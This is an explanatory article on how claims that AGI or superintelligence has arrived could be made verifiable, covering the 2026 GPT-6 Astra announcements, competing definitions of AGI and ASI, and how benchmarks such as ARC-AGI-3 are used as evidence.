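# Verifiable conditions and capability benchmarks as criteria for declaring AGI or superintelligence

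## Claims that AGI has arrived, and what they need to be checkable

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an AI model called GPT-6 Astra. At the launch briefing the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Several researchers disagreed. Others doubted that anyone could settle the question, since AGI has no agreed definition or accepted test.

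An arrival claim is a statement that a particular system is AGI or superintelligent. People often conflate AGI with artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far surpasses people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, distinguishes them by treating breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, could attempt almost anything that a user put into words, but they did most of it badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call ASI. Two people can therefore agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

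People who claim that AGI has arrived most often cite a score on a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with one another or with people. Some writers ask instead for a verifiable condition, which is a requirement set in advance, with a procedure that lets someone other than the claimant check whether the system meets it.

### What Brockman and Huang said

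Brockman hedged on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He told the briefing that when people look back and ask which system was the first AGI, "it might be about this model". Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". He had been even vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

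OpenAI did not adopt its president's opinion. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the world's most intelligent model and listed benchmark scores. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) attributed to the company a statement that Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI, which is weaker than what Brockman said and doesn't commit OpenAI to much.

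Huang said without reservation that AGI had arrived. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would follow. These figures indicate computing power but don't measure what Astra can do.

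Huang had made a similar claim in March to the podcaster Lex Fridman, when he defined AGI as an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that makes an app that goes viral, is worth a billion dollars for a while and then "kind of dies away". R&D World calls this definition modest, but Huang had no company that met it. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, pointed out that the September post left out the billion-dollar standard. The post gave no other definition. The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could meet the standard in theory, but that until somebody sees such a business "it's a hypothetical".

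The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined both September statements a week after the launch. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), concludes that neither "specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". The Next Web, however, reports that Brockman relied on OpenAI's own phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase is hard to check. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, points out that it doesn't specify which humans, smarter at what, in which environments, or with what tools or memory.

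### How researchers responded

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, thought the model a genuine advance but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. Both men were making predictions, much as Brockman was stating a belief, but Walsh's could at least be confirmed by testing one child and Astra on one task.

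Other objections rest on different ideas of what AGI is. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI when it was unfashionable, found that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But a system that does whatever an accomplished researcher can do, only faster, would count as AGI on many readings of "matches people", so his report could support either side. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, also said that AGI had not arrived. He told Roytburg that he had spent three hours supervising a model while it moved his playlists from one music service to another, but that model was GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, so the anecdote is weak evidence about Astra.

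ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test Brockman had cited, also declined to call Astra AGI. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next and 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day Astra launched, ARC Prize called this a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

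Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things for which nobody had directly trained them. If they were right, Astra is an improvement on existing AGI rather than the first, and its release date has no special importance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the same Information Age article that reported Brockman's claim.

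### The four parts of a checkable claim

Anyone who wants to check an arrival claim needs four things: a definition, a threshold, evidence and a certifier.

Whether a claim that AGI has arrived is true can depend on the claimant's definition. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An autonomous system that outperformed humans at most paid jobs after enormous training on each, but learned a new card game more slowly than a teenager, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's. Brockman and Huang did not say which definition, if either, they were using.

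A threshold is the level of performance that counts as AGI. "Most economically valuable work" could mean 51% of jobs or 95% of them, done as well as an average worker or as well as a good one. One group of researchers defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult and has turned that definition into a numerical scale. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% on it. Such a scale measures progress, but someone still has to specify beforehand whether AGI begins at 100% or at 90%. The closest thing to a threshold in the September statements is Brockman's remark about "most people's" threshold. A survey could in principle establish where that lies, but he cited none.

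The claims were much stronger on evidence. OpenAI published dozens of scores, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Astra had also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, where the previous bound was 240. The same post gives 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of practical work. Without a definition of AGI, there is no way to tell which of these numbers bears on whether Astra qualifies, and an admirer and a critic can each quote from the same post. Some also doubted the scores themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers and benchmark makers attributed the record results to heavy prompt optimisation, meaning careful tuning of a model's instructions.

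Evidence also has to be about the system named in the claim. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A week after the launch, the proof had not yet been independently reviewed. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had put it into a form a computer could check. As the AGI Society observes, Astra cannot necessarily do alone what several systems can do together.

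The certifier is the person or body with authority to say that a condition has been met. Brockman gave that role to the public, while Huang in effect took it himself, and one cryptocurrency executive praised him as the "most credible referee". Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and he plainly did. The Next Web reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and the 400,000 chips in Huang's post are future sales. This incentive doesn't make his claim wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to check it, and no regulator certifies AGI.

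OpenAI made a more exact claim in the same week, when it announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios explains that level as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This claim had a definition with a threshold, and evidence from both the company's own tests and outside experts. It also had consequences, since OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Its weakness was that OpenAI certified the result itself. Breaking into computers is also far easier to define than general intelligence.

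### Where benchmarks and conditions overlap

A benchmark can be part of a verifiable condition for declaring AGI. Whether a claim that AGI has arrived can be checked depends on when the claimant picks the test and the passing score, and on who does the marking.

Suppose a developer announces in January that it will call its next system AGI if the system completes at least 90 of 100 new tasks, which a university will write, keep secret and mark. In June the system completes 84, and everyone can see that the claim has failed. This developer used the benchmark as a verifiable condition. A second developer announces nothing in January. In June it runs its system on forty public benchmarks, finds a score of 97% on one of them and declares AGI. This developer used the benchmark only as an illustration, because no result could have counted against its claim. The score may be accurate and reproducible,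 but the developer was free to look for a high one and build the announcement around it.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 falls between these cases. ARC Prize, an outside body, built the test, fixed the human comparison before launch and did the scoring. It would not tie any score to AGI, and no one else had done so beforehand. It does say it expects a future AGI to solve the benchmark with the standard set-up, which makes success there necessary for AGI but not sufficient to establish it.

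A condition can also be verifiable but badly chosen. If the university's 100 tasks were all crossword puzzles, the first developer's claim would be just as easy to check but almost worthless as evidence of AGI. Fixing the test in advance stops a claimant from changing the standard later, but it does not show that the standard was a good one.

### What depends on a declaration

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its partner and investor, used to contain terms about AGI, and the interviewer in Stratechery remarked with some relief that the definition was finally out of it. When rights or payments depend on whether AGI exists, a vague definition can lead to lawsuits. A legislature that attached duties to AGI would face the same problem, and there is already pressure for government action. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter in July that asked the US government to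 pace AI development. On the day of Huang's post, he called for extreme caution and said that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace.

It is hard to tell from market prices whether investors believe AGI has arrived. On the first trading day after Huang's post, CoreWeave, a computing company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15% and Nvidia fell 2%. Luria's explanation was that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, which would be good news for its partners whatever anyone called the model. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a useful signal, and that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a cleaner one. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, and Astra hardly moved them. The small change is evidence about how much growth investors expect, but it would not rule out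 a system that matches people at cognitive tasks and that businesses are slow to adopt.

The lack of a definition affects forecasts most directly, because a prediction of AGI by 2030 cannot turn out right or wrong until the forecaster and the audience agree on what would count. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, avoided this problem at the end of 2024 by betting on a written list of ten tasks, specifying that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus could ask whether it had made progress on any of the tasks.

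## Existing definitions of AGI and superintelligence

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine prominent definitions of AGI or something close to it. It traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Later definitions mostly drop the comparison with the brain and differ on what a machine has to achieve. Some are based on the tasks it can do, and others on how it ranks against people, how it performs on tests of separate mental abilities, or how efficiently it learns.

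### Doing what people can do

Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term "AGI" among computer scientists in 2001, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. As Morris and colleagues point out, this leaves open which tasks and which people. The definition includes tasks that most people can do but that may be hard for a machine, such as remembering a new colleague's name until the next day. A machine that couldn't do this would fall short even if it could prove theorems, which few people can do.

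In 2015, Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". In 2022, Marcus defined it as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability that match a person's. OpenAI's charter defines AGI only in terms of economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a far more demanding sample definition, under which AGI arrives when a machine outdoes even the smartest people at every human cognitive skill. Many writers would call such a system superintelligent.

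Four academics at the University of California San Diego think that language models have already met the ordinary standard. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the argument in *Nature* in early 2026, under the title "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". In the account that Erika Johnson wrote for their university, they look for breadth, meaning abilities in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. No individual person knows everything or avoids all mistakes, so a test that demands this of a machine is stricter than the one people apply to each other. Chen puts the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

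Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for AGI into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Alan Turing had in mind in 1950 when he asked whether a machine could pass for a person in writing. In a March 2025 study by other researchers at their university, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. The expert tier covers gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the expert tier. They did not require the superhuman tier for AGI, as few humans reach it. They did not require a body either, and cited Stephen Hawking, who interacted almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

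Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that good results on separate tasks don't amount to general intelligence. They argue that developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on close imitations, and that performance then drops in real settings that differ only modestly from the tests. They also distrust behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them succeeded with pictures they had never seen, which did not show that pigeons reason flexibly. Their most direct evidence about language models is a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, while people tended to hold back.

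The news study weakens Chen and colleagues' argument less than it might seem to. Misplaced confidence is itself a kind of behaviour, and a wider test would catch it, so the study is a reason to distrust narrow tests rather than to give up on testing. Another part of the reply looks weaker in light of newer results. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI proofs of open problems from the Erdős list (named after the mathematician Paul Erdős) as recombinations of existing techniques, and noted that some of those problems were merely obscure. Researchers have since used AI to put forward a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, cites this proof among several recent results. The critics' complaint that models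 depend on people to set up and correct their work is harder to dismiss, but whether it counts against general intelligence depends on whether the definition includes autonomy.

Other replies question the premises. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* claim to functionalism, roughly the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept every test result and still deny that the models are intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of different abilities, so it answers the question in the *Nature* title with both yes and no.

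### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues place AI systems on a grid instead of classifying them as AGI or not. The rows rank performance relative to people, and the columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The example systems in the grid date from 2023.

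| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
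| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet (this cell is ASI) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, a system has to match the median among adults who are literate and fluent in English. This comparison group, or human baseline, sets a higher bar than the phrase "average person" suggests.

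A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but it was only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging AGI. They also placed other people's definitions on the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought AGI had arrived by 2023, and their definition fits Emerging. Legg's and Shanahan's definitions fit Competent best, and OpenAI's fits Exceptional, three levels above Emerging.

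Autonomy has a separate scale. It runs from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI acts as a fully autonomous agent. In between, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator or an expert. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but the people who deploy a system choose which level to use. A model that works only when someone consults it could be AGI on the grid and still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which specifies autonomous systems. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also makes autonomy part of its definition, describing "full" AGI as performing roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better without needing help or oversight.

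The grid does not yet work as a test because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's performance is uneven. For now, a critic can refute a rating by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but confirming one is much harder because it requires a broad benchmark that testers keep extending with new tasks. The paper describes such a benchmark but does not build it.

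According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the grid's two columns, "narrow" and "general", for treating generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they gave generality five levels of its own, based on the range of tasks that an agent masters. That would help describe a system that handles half of all office work but no creative work, since neither "narrow" nor "general" fits it well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that there is no established procedure for revising the grid's levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that these decisions remain tied to the company that wrote the framework. That company could move a threshold just as its own model approached it.

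### Ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of what the grid lacks. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both versatility (the breadth of its abilities) and proficiency (their depth). Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built over more than a century by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad domains from the theory and adapts the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people.

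Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 in this domain, losing 2 points for induction and 1 for adaptation. The ten domain scores add up to a percentage, and 100% means AGI.

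| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's score is capped, which stops a model from making up for a weakness in one domain with exceptional performance in another. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a successor that proved famous conjectures would score no higher there. Very different systems can still have the same total if it is below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage and be seriously impaired by what amounts to amnesia. They recommend reporting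 all ten domain scores along with the total.

"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten domains equally and acknowledges that this is a choice. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine domains shrank in proportion, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 51% with no change in the model. The weights affect how close a model appears to be to 100%, but not whether it gets there. Totals can also vary between graders, because the framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but it also makes the scores somewhat less precise.

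It is also uncertain whether tests designed for people measure the intended abilities in machines. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that many such tests may lack this property, called construct validity, when applied to AI. In people, the ability to repeat a long list of numbers tends to go with good working memory in general, but we can't assume the same link in a language model.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether workarounds for missing abilities should count. Developers compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long input that contains everything it might need, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues want definitions to consider what a system can do and ignore how it does it. By that principle, a model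 that reliably consults its own notes has done the task, and workarounds matter only if they fail in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to fail when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

GPT-5's 57% score also conflicts with the *Nature* argument, although both compare AI with an individual person rather than with humanity as a whole. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts in the retrieval domain. Chen and colleagues answer this sort of objection by noting that people have false memories too. Their reply is a reason not to demand perfection from the models, but it doesn't address memory storage, which tests whether a system can remember the gist of last week's conversation.

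In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so their published figures don't show how close Astra came.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, objects to judging intelligence by skill mainly because a score, such as 10 out of 10 for mathematics, does not show how much practice it took. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for priors (what the system knew at the start), experience (how much practice it had) and generalization difficulty (roughly how far the test departs from the practice).

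If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new board game equally well, one after 30 games and the other after 30 million, Chollet would rate the first as far more intelligent. He argues that without a limit on practice or built-in knowledge, developers can reach any level of skill they like at a single task, and the result shows nothing about how the program would cope with another.

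His formal account separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. For example, the system could be a procedure for training neural networks on games, and the skill program could be a finished network that plays one game. During training, the system repeatedly produces a program, receives feedback on how it scores in some situation, and updates itself. During evaluation, the final program runs in new situations without further help from the system. This evaluation measures skill, and judging intelligence also requires knowing what went into the training.

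A fair comparison between people and machines therefore needs tasks for which both start with the same knowledge. Chollet proposes using only knowledge people seem to have from birth: that the world contains solid, lasting objects, that some of them pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Such a test can't use language, or even arrows, because people have to learn what those mean. This restriction is hard to apply strictly to language models, because their training text may already describe many of the tasks someone might test them on.

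*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all that people mean by the word. Chollet did not claim that it was. He offered a definition that researchers could act on and wrote that many others might be valid. His definition has no threshold, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI sets one at the efficiency of a human learner.

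Chollet argues that human intelligence is highly specialised, so a measure of intelligence must state the range of tasks it covers. He uses human tasks because they are the only range that people can currently assess in a meaningful way. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also emphasises the speed of learning and describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities, but it rejects the human yardstick. The paper argues that there is no reason to expect the best machines to have the same abilities as humans. If human abilities are just one specialised set among many, a machine that matches people is similar to them but has not reached a special level of intelligence, which changes what it would mean to declare AGI on that basis.

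### Universal intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter took the opposite course from Chollet and removed humans from the definition altogether. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

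Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is anything the agent interacts with, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will win half the time and one that always guesses two will win a quarter of the time, so the first has the higher expected reward.

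$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no short description. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every additional bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the sum ($\Sigma$) over all environments of this weight multiplied by the agent's expected reward.

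The weights implement Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They also give specialised systems low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere, so its $\Upsilon$ is very low. Legg and Hutter think a crude program that only records which actions have earned reward would score higher, because it would do slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

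No one can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real system, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter accepted this limitation from the start and defended their definition by analogy with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They argued that it is better to have the right definition and admit that every test of it is partial. The same objection applies to defining AGI as passing a named benchmark.

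Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard that Chen and colleagues abandoned. The definition supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues on breadth, since an agent has to succeed across a vast range of environments. It doesn't support their case against judging by behaviour, because an agent's score, $\Upsilon$, depends only on the rewards it collects, not on how it works inside. The definition also doesn't identify a human level, and Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a person would score, given how much of the brain serves the human senses.

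### Superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name: an AI that is far better than humans at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". The top cell of the Levels grid is less demanding in that it requires no particular margin, so a system slightly better than the best human at a wide range of tasks would qualify. It is more demanding in that the system has to beat every human, whereas Bostrom's phrase doesn't specify which humans he means.

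Genewein and colleagues, whose report first appeared in June 2026, set a much higher bar for superintelligence. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, the same as Competent AGI on the grid. They define an ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts worked on a single problem for ten years, an ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. One reason they compare an ASI with a group is that it may consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

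The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the human standard would keep rising as people acquired better tools, and at the extreme the experts could build an ASI to solve the problem for them. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that performs just as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. They decided against this because it might set the bar even higher, and because people could wrongly conclude from it that humans would no longer help decide what is worth doing. The definition they kept specifies its comparison group precisely, but nobody could assemble that group. A system that equalled human experts at everything without surpassing them would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

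They place a theoretical limit, Universal AI, above ASI and identify it with AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised. AIXI initially treats every computable environment as possible and gives more weight to simpler ones. It revises those weights after each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-term reward. By construction, it achieves the highest possible $\Upsilon$, so no other agent does better on the weighted average of all environments, although one may do better in a particular environment.

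AIXI cannot run on any computer, and real systems can only approach it from below. It implies that intelligence lies on a continuum that extends well past the human level, which Genewein and colleagues use to justify leaving the boundaries of AGI and ASI rough. Rough boundaries are reasonable in a forecast of how AI might develop, but they don't help someone decide whether a particular system is AGI or ASI.

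### One uneven system under each definition

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because the abilities of current models are similarly uneven. Suppose examiners test a hypothetical system, Heron, on 100 cognitive tasks. It outperforms 99% of skilled adults on 70 of them and 60% of skilled adults on another 15. On the last 15 it does worse than most people. Ten of these require remembering something from an earlier day, and Heron retains nothing overnight. The other five require learning an unfamiliar skill, for which Heron needs thousands of attempts and a person needs about ten. Heron gets full marks in nine of the ten psychometric domains and zero for long-term memory storage.

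| Definition | Verdict on Heron | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Goertzel | Not AGI | People can typically remember yesterday |
| Chen and colleagues | Probably AGI | It is expert in many fields, and they don't require mastery of every task |
| Morris and colleagues | Emerging, Competent or Exceptional AGI | The rating depends on what "most tasks" means |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | It scores 90%, and AGI requires 100% |
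| Chollet, with ARC Prize's threshold | Not AGI | It needs far more practice than a person does |
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | Nobody can compute its score, and there is no threshold |
| Bostrom | Not superintelligent | On 30 of the tasks it is not far above people |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI, but not ASI | It beats the median on most tasks but falls behind single experts on some |

Heron's rating on the Levels grid depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". If "most" means more than half, Heron is Exceptional AGI, because it reaches the 99th percentile on 70 tasks. If it means 80%, Heron is only Competent, because it reaches the median on 85 tasks. At 90%, it drops to Emerging, ChatGPT's level in 2023. An examiner who required the ability to learn new skills could refuse Heron a higher rating whatever the percentage.

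Suppose Heron's developer gives it a day-to-day memory as good as a person's, and its scores on the ten memory tasks rise to the 60th percentile. Heron's psychometric score goes from 90% to 100%, which makes it AGI under that definition. On the grid, it reaches the median on 95 tasks and becomes Competent even at the 90% bar. It is still not AGI under Chollet's definition with ARC Prize's threshold, because it still needs thousands of attempts to learn an unfamiliar skill.

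## How a benchmark score is used as evidence of general intelligence

Applying any of these definitions to a real system requires a test, usually a benchmark. The argument from a benchmark score to AGI has seven steps. Testers choose tasks, measure how well people do them, and set a scoring rule. They run the system inside a harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. They combine the results into one number and compare it with a threshold. Then someone concludes that the system has a general ability rather than skill at only those tasks. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong, even if the arithmetic is right.

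ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game benchmark that Brockman cited for Astra, is a good example because ARC Prize has published the scoring rule, the testing software and much of the data on human players.

### Choosing the tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third benchmark, reports that people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task.

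ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. In cd82, one of the games in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player must work out that the goal is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that literacy and cultural knowledge would give no advantage.

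This choice of tasks favours people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers tried 414 candidate games on people, about ten to a game, and considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The statement that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is therefore partly a result of dropping or revising the games they couldn't solve. A low AI score shows a weakness that the designers were looking for, but it is poor evidence of how the system compares with people at cognitive tasks in general. A high score is more impressive because the system has succeeded at games picked to favour people.

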